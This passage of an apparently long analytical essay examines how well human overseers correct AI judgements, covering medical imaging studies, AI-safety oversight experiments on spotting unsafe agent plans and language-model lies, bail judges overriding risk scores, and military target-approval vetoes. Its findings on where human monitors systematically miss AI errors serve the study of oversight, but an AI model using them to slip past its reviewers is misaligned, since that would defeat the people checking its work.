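| Knee MRI | 80.2% | 76.3% | 77.3% | 66% | 20% | 45% |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 83.5% | 73.0% | 77.9% | 49% | 16% | 37% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 80.8% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 39% | 10% | 48% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80.0% | 82.6% | 84.2% | 63% | 10% | 60% |
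| Colorectal lesions | 72.9% | 76.9% | 80.2% | 42% | 5% | 74% |
| Spinal X-rays | 77.8% | 78.8% | 88.2% | 86% | 11% | 69% |

As in the meta-analysis, the studies in which people improved on the AI are those in which people alone were more accurate than it. The share of the AI's errors that people catch is a poor predictor of whether they improve its accuracy. Radiologists reading knee scans caught 66% of the AI's errors but lowered its accuracy by 3 points, because they also changed a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones. The endoscopists caught only 42% of errors but changed only 5% of correct answers to wrong ones, and they raised the AI's accuracy by more than 7 points.

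Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts don't fit that account very well. When clinicians in those four studies were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their right answer 85% to 91% of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer 59% to 84% of the time. Like the people judging coloured dots, they trusted themselves on too little evidence rather than deferring too much. The endoscopists, by contrast, gave up their wrong answers in 77% of the cases where the AI was right.

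The clinicians committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which protects their independence but may also make them reluctant to change their minds. All seven studies used this order, so they can't show how much it affected the results.

Five of the studies used a simulated AI, and only one of those was a success, while both studies with a real AI were. Two studies are too few to draw conclusions from, but a simulated AI may make mistakes that look different from a real one's, and the share of mistakes an overseer catches depends on what they look like. The largest gain, 10 points on spinal X-rays, is also the least certain. The paper describes seven orthopaedists and 12 images, which would produce 84 judgements, but it counts 288. Even if 288 is right, 12 images are weak evidence for a gain of that size.

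### Help that makes people err like the machine

People overseeing AI often have help from an AI as they judge, and that help can change which errors they make. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, with 416 online workers and 3,957 items. The tasks resembled AI oversight, such as recognising an AI agent's unsafe plan or a language model's lie. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

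Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. People's errors were less correlated with the models' errors (φ = 0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (φ = 0.60), so a person was a better source of corrections than a second model.

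This opportunity is large partly because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which the AI models they used for screening scored below 70%.

The researchers then tried two forms of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and with none marked as its top choice. In the second, Gemini divided the task into subtasks, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

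| | No help | Candidate answers from Sonnet | No help | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model used for comparison | Sonnet | Sonnet | Gemini | Gemini |
| People right when the model is wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| People right when the model is right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| People right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Model right alone | 65.3% | 65.3% | 63.4% | 63.4% |

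People with help were about as accurate overall as people without it, but they were right much less often on the items that the model got wrong. With candidate answers, the share of all items on which people could have corrected Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%. An organisation that checked only its overseers' overall accuracy would not notice this drop. On detailed unsafe plans, where a miss is presumably worse than a false alarm, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

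Offering alternatives did little to help people notice that Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong. When another listed candidate was correct, people who chose from the list picked it only 11% of the time in a dataset of lies by language models and 16% of the time in a dataset about emotionally sensitive conversations. They would have done better on these items by picking at random. The weakness of the subtasks was that Gemini filled in 96% of them on questions about cultural knowledge, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

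People with Gemini's subtasks did score about a point higher than Gemini alone, but this took three people per item. The effects also varied widely between datasets. Both kinds of help improved accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias, while candidate answers reduced it by 26 points on factual questions. The assisting models had no web search on those factual questions, although the models used for comparison did, so help from models with search might have done less harm. Shi and colleagues also warn that the comparisons between conditions are observational and don't identify the effect of the help itself.

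An alternative is to collect both answers and let a statistical rule choose between them. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, which biases the comparison in the rules' favor, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below the better single source. Confidence was too weak a guide to who was right. On the 0.5 to 1 scale for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, Gemini's 0.68 and the level of agreement among the three people 0.64.

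Xu and colleagues had found a similar result in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with a machine that had a larger lead over people. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of 952 test questions, and the majority answer of human raters was right on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The best rule for choosing between them scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini alone, or about four questions. The study had roughly a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

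The AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on the questions about deception. Human and machine errors also differed most on these questions, so people could have corrected some of the AI's errors, but the rule had no way to find them.

Xu's team also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on questions where it had little confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, a difference of less than one question in 122. Seeing the two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could easily be due to chance.

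Both studies used online workers, many of whom lacked the knowledge some questions required. The studies test whether people and machines err on different cases and whether confidence can identify those cases. They provide much less evidence about what a specialist, or a person with information the machine never received, could add.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges are specialists and do have such information. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention, but the judge may disagree. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures the results in a large mid-Atlantic city that had long used such an algorithm.

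Judges' performance is difficult to measure because a judge who releases more people will see more misconduct, even if she is excellent at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. In signal detection terms, this removes the judge's criterion from the comparison and leaves her ability to tell risky defendants from safe ones.

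The other difficulty is that nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the fact that the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the defendants whom the algorithm considers low-risk, and another releases 95%. Since the two judges see similar defendants, the difference in misconduct gives some idea of how the additional 15% behave. Extending the trend across many judges gives an estimate of what would happen if the court released everyone in the group.

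On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm. About 10% of judges improved on the algorithm and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by tossing a coin. The estimates depend on extending the trend correctly, but they were similar under several methods and for several definitions of misconduct. They cover only one city and one algorithm, and a weaker algorithm would have been easier to beat.

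Overrides in other fields have a similarly mixed record. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a test hired worse employees, and in which most departures from a guideline on treating irregular heartbeats had no measurable justification. In another study they cite, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, possibly because they knew more.

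Judges also respond to pressures that have little to do with the evidence about a defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. The scrutiny seems to have shifted their criterion for detention without making them any better at identifying which defendants would commit misconduct.

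Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. Releasing someone on an algorithm's advice may be easier to defend than releasing them against it. If so, a judge's override reflects the consequences for the judge as well as the evidence, and those consequences may differ from the ones for the public.

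The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that wasn't recorded. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted judges' release decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges' actual decisions were more accurate than the predicted ones, so the unrecorded information helped them. The worse judges did less well than the predictions of their own decisions, because the unrecorded information was mostly noise for them.

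In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted more to dramatic events. After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants without detectably reducing misconduct. They treated the arrest as a reason to detain people it had nothing to do with.

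The two groups had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court that wanted only the better judges to override could therefore hardly choose them by seniority. It would have to examine each judge's record and use a method like this one to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

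## What do the conditions imply for identifying military targets?

Several armed forces now use AI to help people choose targets. The US military's Maven Smart System combines sensor data with computer vision to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that American units using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

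US policy still requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Whether that judgement makes the labels more accurate depends on what the operator can see, what else they know, how long they have to decide, and which labels they may reverse.

### An operator who can only veto

In a common arrangement, the weapon engages an object only if the machine labels it a target and the operator approves, so the operator can reverse a "target" label but not a "non-target" label. Compared with the machine acting alone, false engagements can only fall and missed targets can only rise.

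Suppose the machine has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The operator approves 90% of true targets and 20% of non-targets, and their errors are independent of the machine's. The effect on 1,000 contacts depends on how many of them are targets:

| | 100 targets, machine alone | 100 targets, with veto | 500 targets, machine alone | 500 targets, with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets engaged | 95 | 85.5 | 475 | 427.5 |
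| Targets missed | 5 | 14.5 | 25 | 72.5 |
| Non-targets engaged | 45 | 9 | 25 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 97.7% | 95% | 92.3% |

The operator reverses 80% of wrong "target" labels and 10% of right ones, so the veto raises accuracy when there are fewer than 8 right "target" labels for each wrong one. With 100 targets, there are 95 right labels and 45 wrong ones, or about 2.1 to 1, so the veto raises accuracy. With 500 targets, the ratio is 19 to 1, and the veto lowers accuracy. The veto makes no difference to accuracy when about 30% of contacts are targets.

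Accuracy may be the wrong measure if false engagements are worse than missed targets. With 500 targets, the veto prevents 20 false engagements but causes 47.5 more missed targets. It therefore reduces total harm if a false engagement is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a missed target. A force that gives sparing civilians that much more weight would want the veto even though it lowers accuracy.

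If the force does care about accuracy, it could keep the veto but require the operator to have stronger evidence before using it. This operator has a sensitivity of about 2.1 and vetoes once the evidence against a target exceeds roughly 1.6 to 1. That threshold is close to the best one for the stream with 100 targets but far too low for the stream with 500. With a threshold of 19 to 1, the operator would veto 37% of the false targets and under 1% of the true ones, and accuracy would rise from 95% to 95.6%.

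Letting this operator also reverse "not a target" labels by the same standard would be disastrous. In the stream with 100 targets, they would recover 4.5 of the 5 missed targets but engage 171 of the 855 objects that the machine had correctly left alone. According to Kahn and colleagues, a real override of this kind happened in 1988, when the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. A veto-only rule would have prohibited that override, but it would also prohibit the rare override in which an operator has excellent evidence that the machine has missed a target.

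### The same picture

An operator who reviews the same image as the machine will probably tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the noise in the operator's evidence correlates at 0.4 with the noise in the machine's, as Steyvers and colleagues estimated for people and image classifiers. The operator then approves about 49% of the non-targets that the machine has mislabelled, instead of the 20% expected if their errors were independent. In the stream with 100 targets, the operator approves 22 false engagements instead of 9, and accuracy is about 96.5% instead of 97.7%.

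This operator still approves only 20% of non-targets in general. A test on randomly chosen images would therefore not reveal the problem, because the machine gets most of them right. To find out how much the veto helps, a force would have to test its operators on the machine's false alarms. It could also give the operator a different kind of sensor, such as an optical camera if the machine relies on electromagnetic signals.

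### Friendly positions and reports from the ground

A map of friendly forces, or a report from soldiers close to the object, can reveal errors that nobody could see in the image. Suppose that 15 of the machine's 45 false targets are friendly vehicles and that the map shows 12 of them. An operator who vetoed only those 12 would raise accuracy by 1.2 percentage points without rejecting any true targets.

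However, the map has to be current. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so an outdated map may protect an enemy vehicle that has moved into a friendly vehicle's old position, and it no longer protects the friendly one. The machine may also already have the map. Kahn and colleagues describe Ukrainian systems, such as Delta, that combine battlefield sensor data and use it to make recommendations. If the operator's map comes from the same system, it is no longer information that only the operator has, and the operator may mistake it for independent confirmation of a label that it helped to produce.

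Some older identification aids rely only on this kind of information. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet responds. A response is strong evidence that the person is a friend, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since a civilian or a friendly soldier whose transponder has failed would not respond either.

In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested how people use such an aid in a simulated shooting task. They varied the aid's reliability for 24 participants and told half of them how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately to the aid's reliability. The override rule would suggest this result, because people need some idea of how often the label is correct to judge when to override it.

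How well the soldier can see also matters. In an older live-fire study, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers fired rifles with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light, and the amount of light significantly affected the results. If friends and enemies are equally common, overruling an aid that is right 60% of the time takes evidence that favors the opposite answer by only 1.5 to 1, but a soldier in poor light may not have even that much.

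### Seeing the machine's confidence

In theory, showing an overseer the strength of the machine's evidence can more than double the accuracy the overseer adds, as it did for the overseer with a *d*′ of 1.5. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested this kind of display with American soldiers in virtual reality. A simulated soldier walked towards each participant, who had to decide from the camouflage whether he was a friend or an enemy. Some cases were harder because the researchers had blended the two sides' patterns. In some blocks of trials, a display above the figure showed the machine's changing estimate of the threat, either as a bar or as a row of ten dots. In others, participants saw only a box around the figure.

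The 29 soldiers in the analysis made errors on 27% of the clearest patterns and 48% of the most evenly blended ones. They also erred more often when the figure started further away (40% against 30%). There was little evidence that showing the machine's estimate changed the error rate.

The dots and the bar may have changed which errors the soldiers made. When a distant figure wore an unblended pattern, the soldiers' "enemy" answers were wrong about 18% of the time with only the box, 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar. Gardony and colleagues think the soldiers trusted the machine more when the figure was hard to see, and gave up some of their usual caution about calling someone an enemy. These percentages are very uncertain, but a wrong "enemy" answer is the mistake that leads to friendly fire. The paper doesn't report how accurate the machine's estimates were, so we can't tell how much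 an ideal user would have gained from them.

### Time to judge

A short deadline makes it harder for a person to judge independently of the machine. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), 17 people watched a landscape from a simulated drone and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. The AI's verdict appeared immediately, as a red or blue marker over the object.

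In low light, people were right about 84% of the time overall but only 43.5% of the time when the AI was wrong. The paper doesn't report the AI's own accuracy, but it can be estimated from other results. Pairs that settle disagreements by coin toss are on average as accurate as individuals, and such pairs were right about 92% of the time when the AI was right. These figures imply that the AI was right about 84% or 85% of the time. People therefore corrected nearly half of its errors but got wrong about 8% of the objects it had labeled correctly, which left them about as accurate as the AI alone. Everyone saw the AI's label for every object, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the deadline.

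Adding more reviewers would have protected more of the AI's correct labels, but would not have caught more of its errors. Baker and colleagues combined the individual answers into simulated teams of eight that decided by majority vote. The teams wrongly changed only 1% of the AI's correct labels, but were still right on only 43% of the objects it got wrong. All eight members had seen the same misleading marker, so voting could cancel out individual mistakes but not the error they shared.

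The researchers also trained a classifier on each person's brain activity, recorded before they answered. For teams of eight, combining these classifiers' outputs gave the right answer 68% of the time when the AI was wrong. Over all the objects, however, the method was right 91.4% of the time, barely more than the 91.1% from weighting the teams' votes by confidence.

The time an operator has for each object depends on how many objects they receive. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) treats the operator's hit rate and false-alarm rate as functions of that number. The machine in the paper decides some cases itself and refers the others to the operator. For each case, it calculates a "referral index", which is the expected loss from its own decision minus the expected loss from the operator's decision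 at a given workload.

One of the paper's examples assigns a loss of 8 to a false alarm, 12 to a miss and 0.5 to a referral. If the classifier gives an object a 40% probability of being hostile, either label has an expected loss of 4.8 without referral. Referring the object to an unhurried operator, who approves 90% of targets and 20% of non-targets, reduces the expected loss by 2.9, to about 1.9 including the referral. If a heavy workload changes those rates to 70% and 40%, referral reduces it by only 0.9. An object that is 95% likely to be hostile should be left to the classifier in both cases, because its expected loss is then only 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 for the referral alone.

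Kaza and colleagues prove that, for any workload, the machine should refer the cases with the highest indices. It can then choose the workload with the lowest total cost. They tested the policy with people who classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile under time pressure. The policy did significantly better than one that ignored the machine's evidence about each object when choosing what to refer.

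A force that requires human approval for every engagement can't use this policy in full, because the machine would classify some targets alone. It can limit the workload only by giving each operator fewer "target" labels to review, for example by raising the machine's cutoff or adding operators. Whether a veto improves accuracy can depend on the workload. In the stream with 100 targets, the unhurried operator raises accuracy from 95% to 97.7%. The hurried operator, who approves 70% of targets and 40% of non-targets, vetoes 27 false targets but also 28.5 true ones, which leaves accuracy slightly below 95%.

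### When the machine contradicts the operator

Operators may also give up a sound judgement when the machine disagrees with it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied this in a simulated drone mission. In each trial, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, some with an enemy symbol and some with an ally symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, although they didn't know that. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

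In the first experiment, with 135 people, first answers were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, people changed their answer in 58% of cases and their accuracy fell to 54%, so they would have done better to ignore the robot. They had some sense of when they had been wrong, since changing 58% of their answers at random would have reduced accuracy to about 46%. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make the stakes feel serious, not to copy military procedures, and participants never found out whether they had been right.

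Kahn and colleagues ran a similar test comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young members of the public who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials, they could check all the relevant features against a guide.

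The cadets were much less likely than the public to adopt wrong advice from the AI. In the easier trials, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way, which is a sensible response to information about reliability. But the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the two groups differed in more than military training, so the study can't show that training made the difference.

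Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. The number of trials casts doubt on that figure. The analysis is supposed to cover only the easier trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it includes 516 cadet trials. The design would produce only about 524 easier trials with AI advice of any kind (236 cadets, five trials each, four-ninths of them with an AI). The analysis therefore seems to include trials where the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so keeping the answer wasn't a rejection of advice.

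The advice in both experiments was right only about half the time, so ignoring it was usually the best policy. People may have kept their own answers more often in the aircraft task because they could check the image, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a memory of a brief flash. Neither experiment shows how operators would treat a machine that is right 95% of the time. With such a machine, rejecting advice too often is a greater danger to accuracy than accepting it too often.

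None of these experiments studied trained operators reviewing a target classifier's labels in actual military use. Applying the gain formula to such a system would require knowing its error rates on real objects, the share of its contacts that are targets, how often operators reverse correct labels, and how often they reverse wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI.

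### How much of the outcome depends on the operator?

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, by Douer and Meyer, asks how much influence the operator has rather than how accurate the result is. It uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. An outcome that never varies has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If *Y* is the machine's label and *Z* is whether the weapon engages, the human's share of responsibility is

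share = *H*(*Z* given *Y*)/*H*(*Z*)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the engagement for someone who knows the machine's label, and the denominator is the uncertainty for someone who doesn't. The share is 0 if the operator always follows the label, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the operator's decisions are unrelated to the label.

In the veto example with 100 targets, the machine labels 140 of the 1,000 contacts as targets, and the operator approves 94.5 of those, or 67.5%. An outcome with that probability has an entropy of 0.91 bits. The weapon never engages the other 860 contacts, so their entropy is zero, and the average over all contacts is 0.14 × 0.91, or 0.127 bits. Without the labels, we would know only that the weapon engages 9.45% of contacts, and the entropy would be 0.451 bits. The operator's share of that entropy is 0.127/0.451, or 28%.

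With 500 targets, the same calculation gives 29%. The operator's share is therefore almost the same in the stream where the veto raises accuracy and the stream where it lowers it. In the stream with 100 targets, an operator who tossed a coin to decide whether to veto each "target" label would have a share of 38%. The share measures how much the operator affects the outcome, but it doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones.

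The paper's own example is an autonomous weapon whose operator has the final word on every object. This operator can also engage objects that the machine has classified as noise, so the control is not veto-only. Targets make up 20% of objects, and both parties use the best criteria for their shared goals. The human's share then depends mainly on how the two sensitivities compare:

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the human's | Human's share |
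|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60% to 80% |
| Equal, both high | 40% to 60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0% |

For the overseer with a *d*′ of 1.5, the share falls quickly as the machine becomes more accurate. With the 90% accurate machine in a balanced stream, they reverse about 36 of every 1,000 labels if they set the bar correctly, and their share is 22%. With the 99% accurate machine, they reverse about 17 of every 100,000, and their share is about 0.2%. They have the same authority over both machines, but their evidence is hardly ever strong enough to justify overriding the more accurate one.

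Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading and futile, because the human may have little effect on the outcome. They also question the distinction between a human "in the loop", who must approve each engagement, and one "on the loop", who must act to stop it. In their model, both have the same share of responsibility because they have the same information and can produce the same outcomes. But the model leaves out time. If the operator doesn't respond before the deadline, the weapon holds fire with a human in the loop and engages with a human on the loop.

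The model also assumes that the operator is rational, knows how reliable the machine is, and has evidence independent of the machine's. Holbrook's participants, for example, had no way of knowing how reliable the robot was. The model further assumes that the operator and the machine's designers agree on how bad each mistake is. If they disagree, the operator's share can be much larger. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is below 10% if their criteria are similar, but 40% to 50% if the criteria differ by more than a factor of ten. An operator who considers false engagements far worse than the designers did would still veto many labels from an excellent machine.

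A low share alone does not justify removing the operator. The measure averages over all cases, so an operator who approves thousands of labels and vetoes one strike on a hospital has a share close to zero, even though that veto may justify having an operator. Law and accountability may also require someone to answer for each engagement, even if that person seldom changes the result. Douer and Meyer call the duties an operator is accountable for "role responsibility" and distinguish them from the operator's causal effect on the outcome.

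People can also affect the outcome before the operator sees a label. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that Israel's use of Lavender, a system that searches databases of suspected combatants, reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. Whoever sets such a level affects every later recommendation, but the ResQu calculation treats the machine's cutoff as given and assigns that person no share of the responsibility. The commanders who choose the cutoff and the review procedures could therefore be partly accountable.

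The operator at the end of the process can still become the "moral crumple zone" that Douer and Meyer warn about, someone who takes the legal and moral blame when the system fails despite having had little control over it. It is hard to defend holding a person accountable for a false engagement if they had 2.5 seconds and only the same image as the machine.
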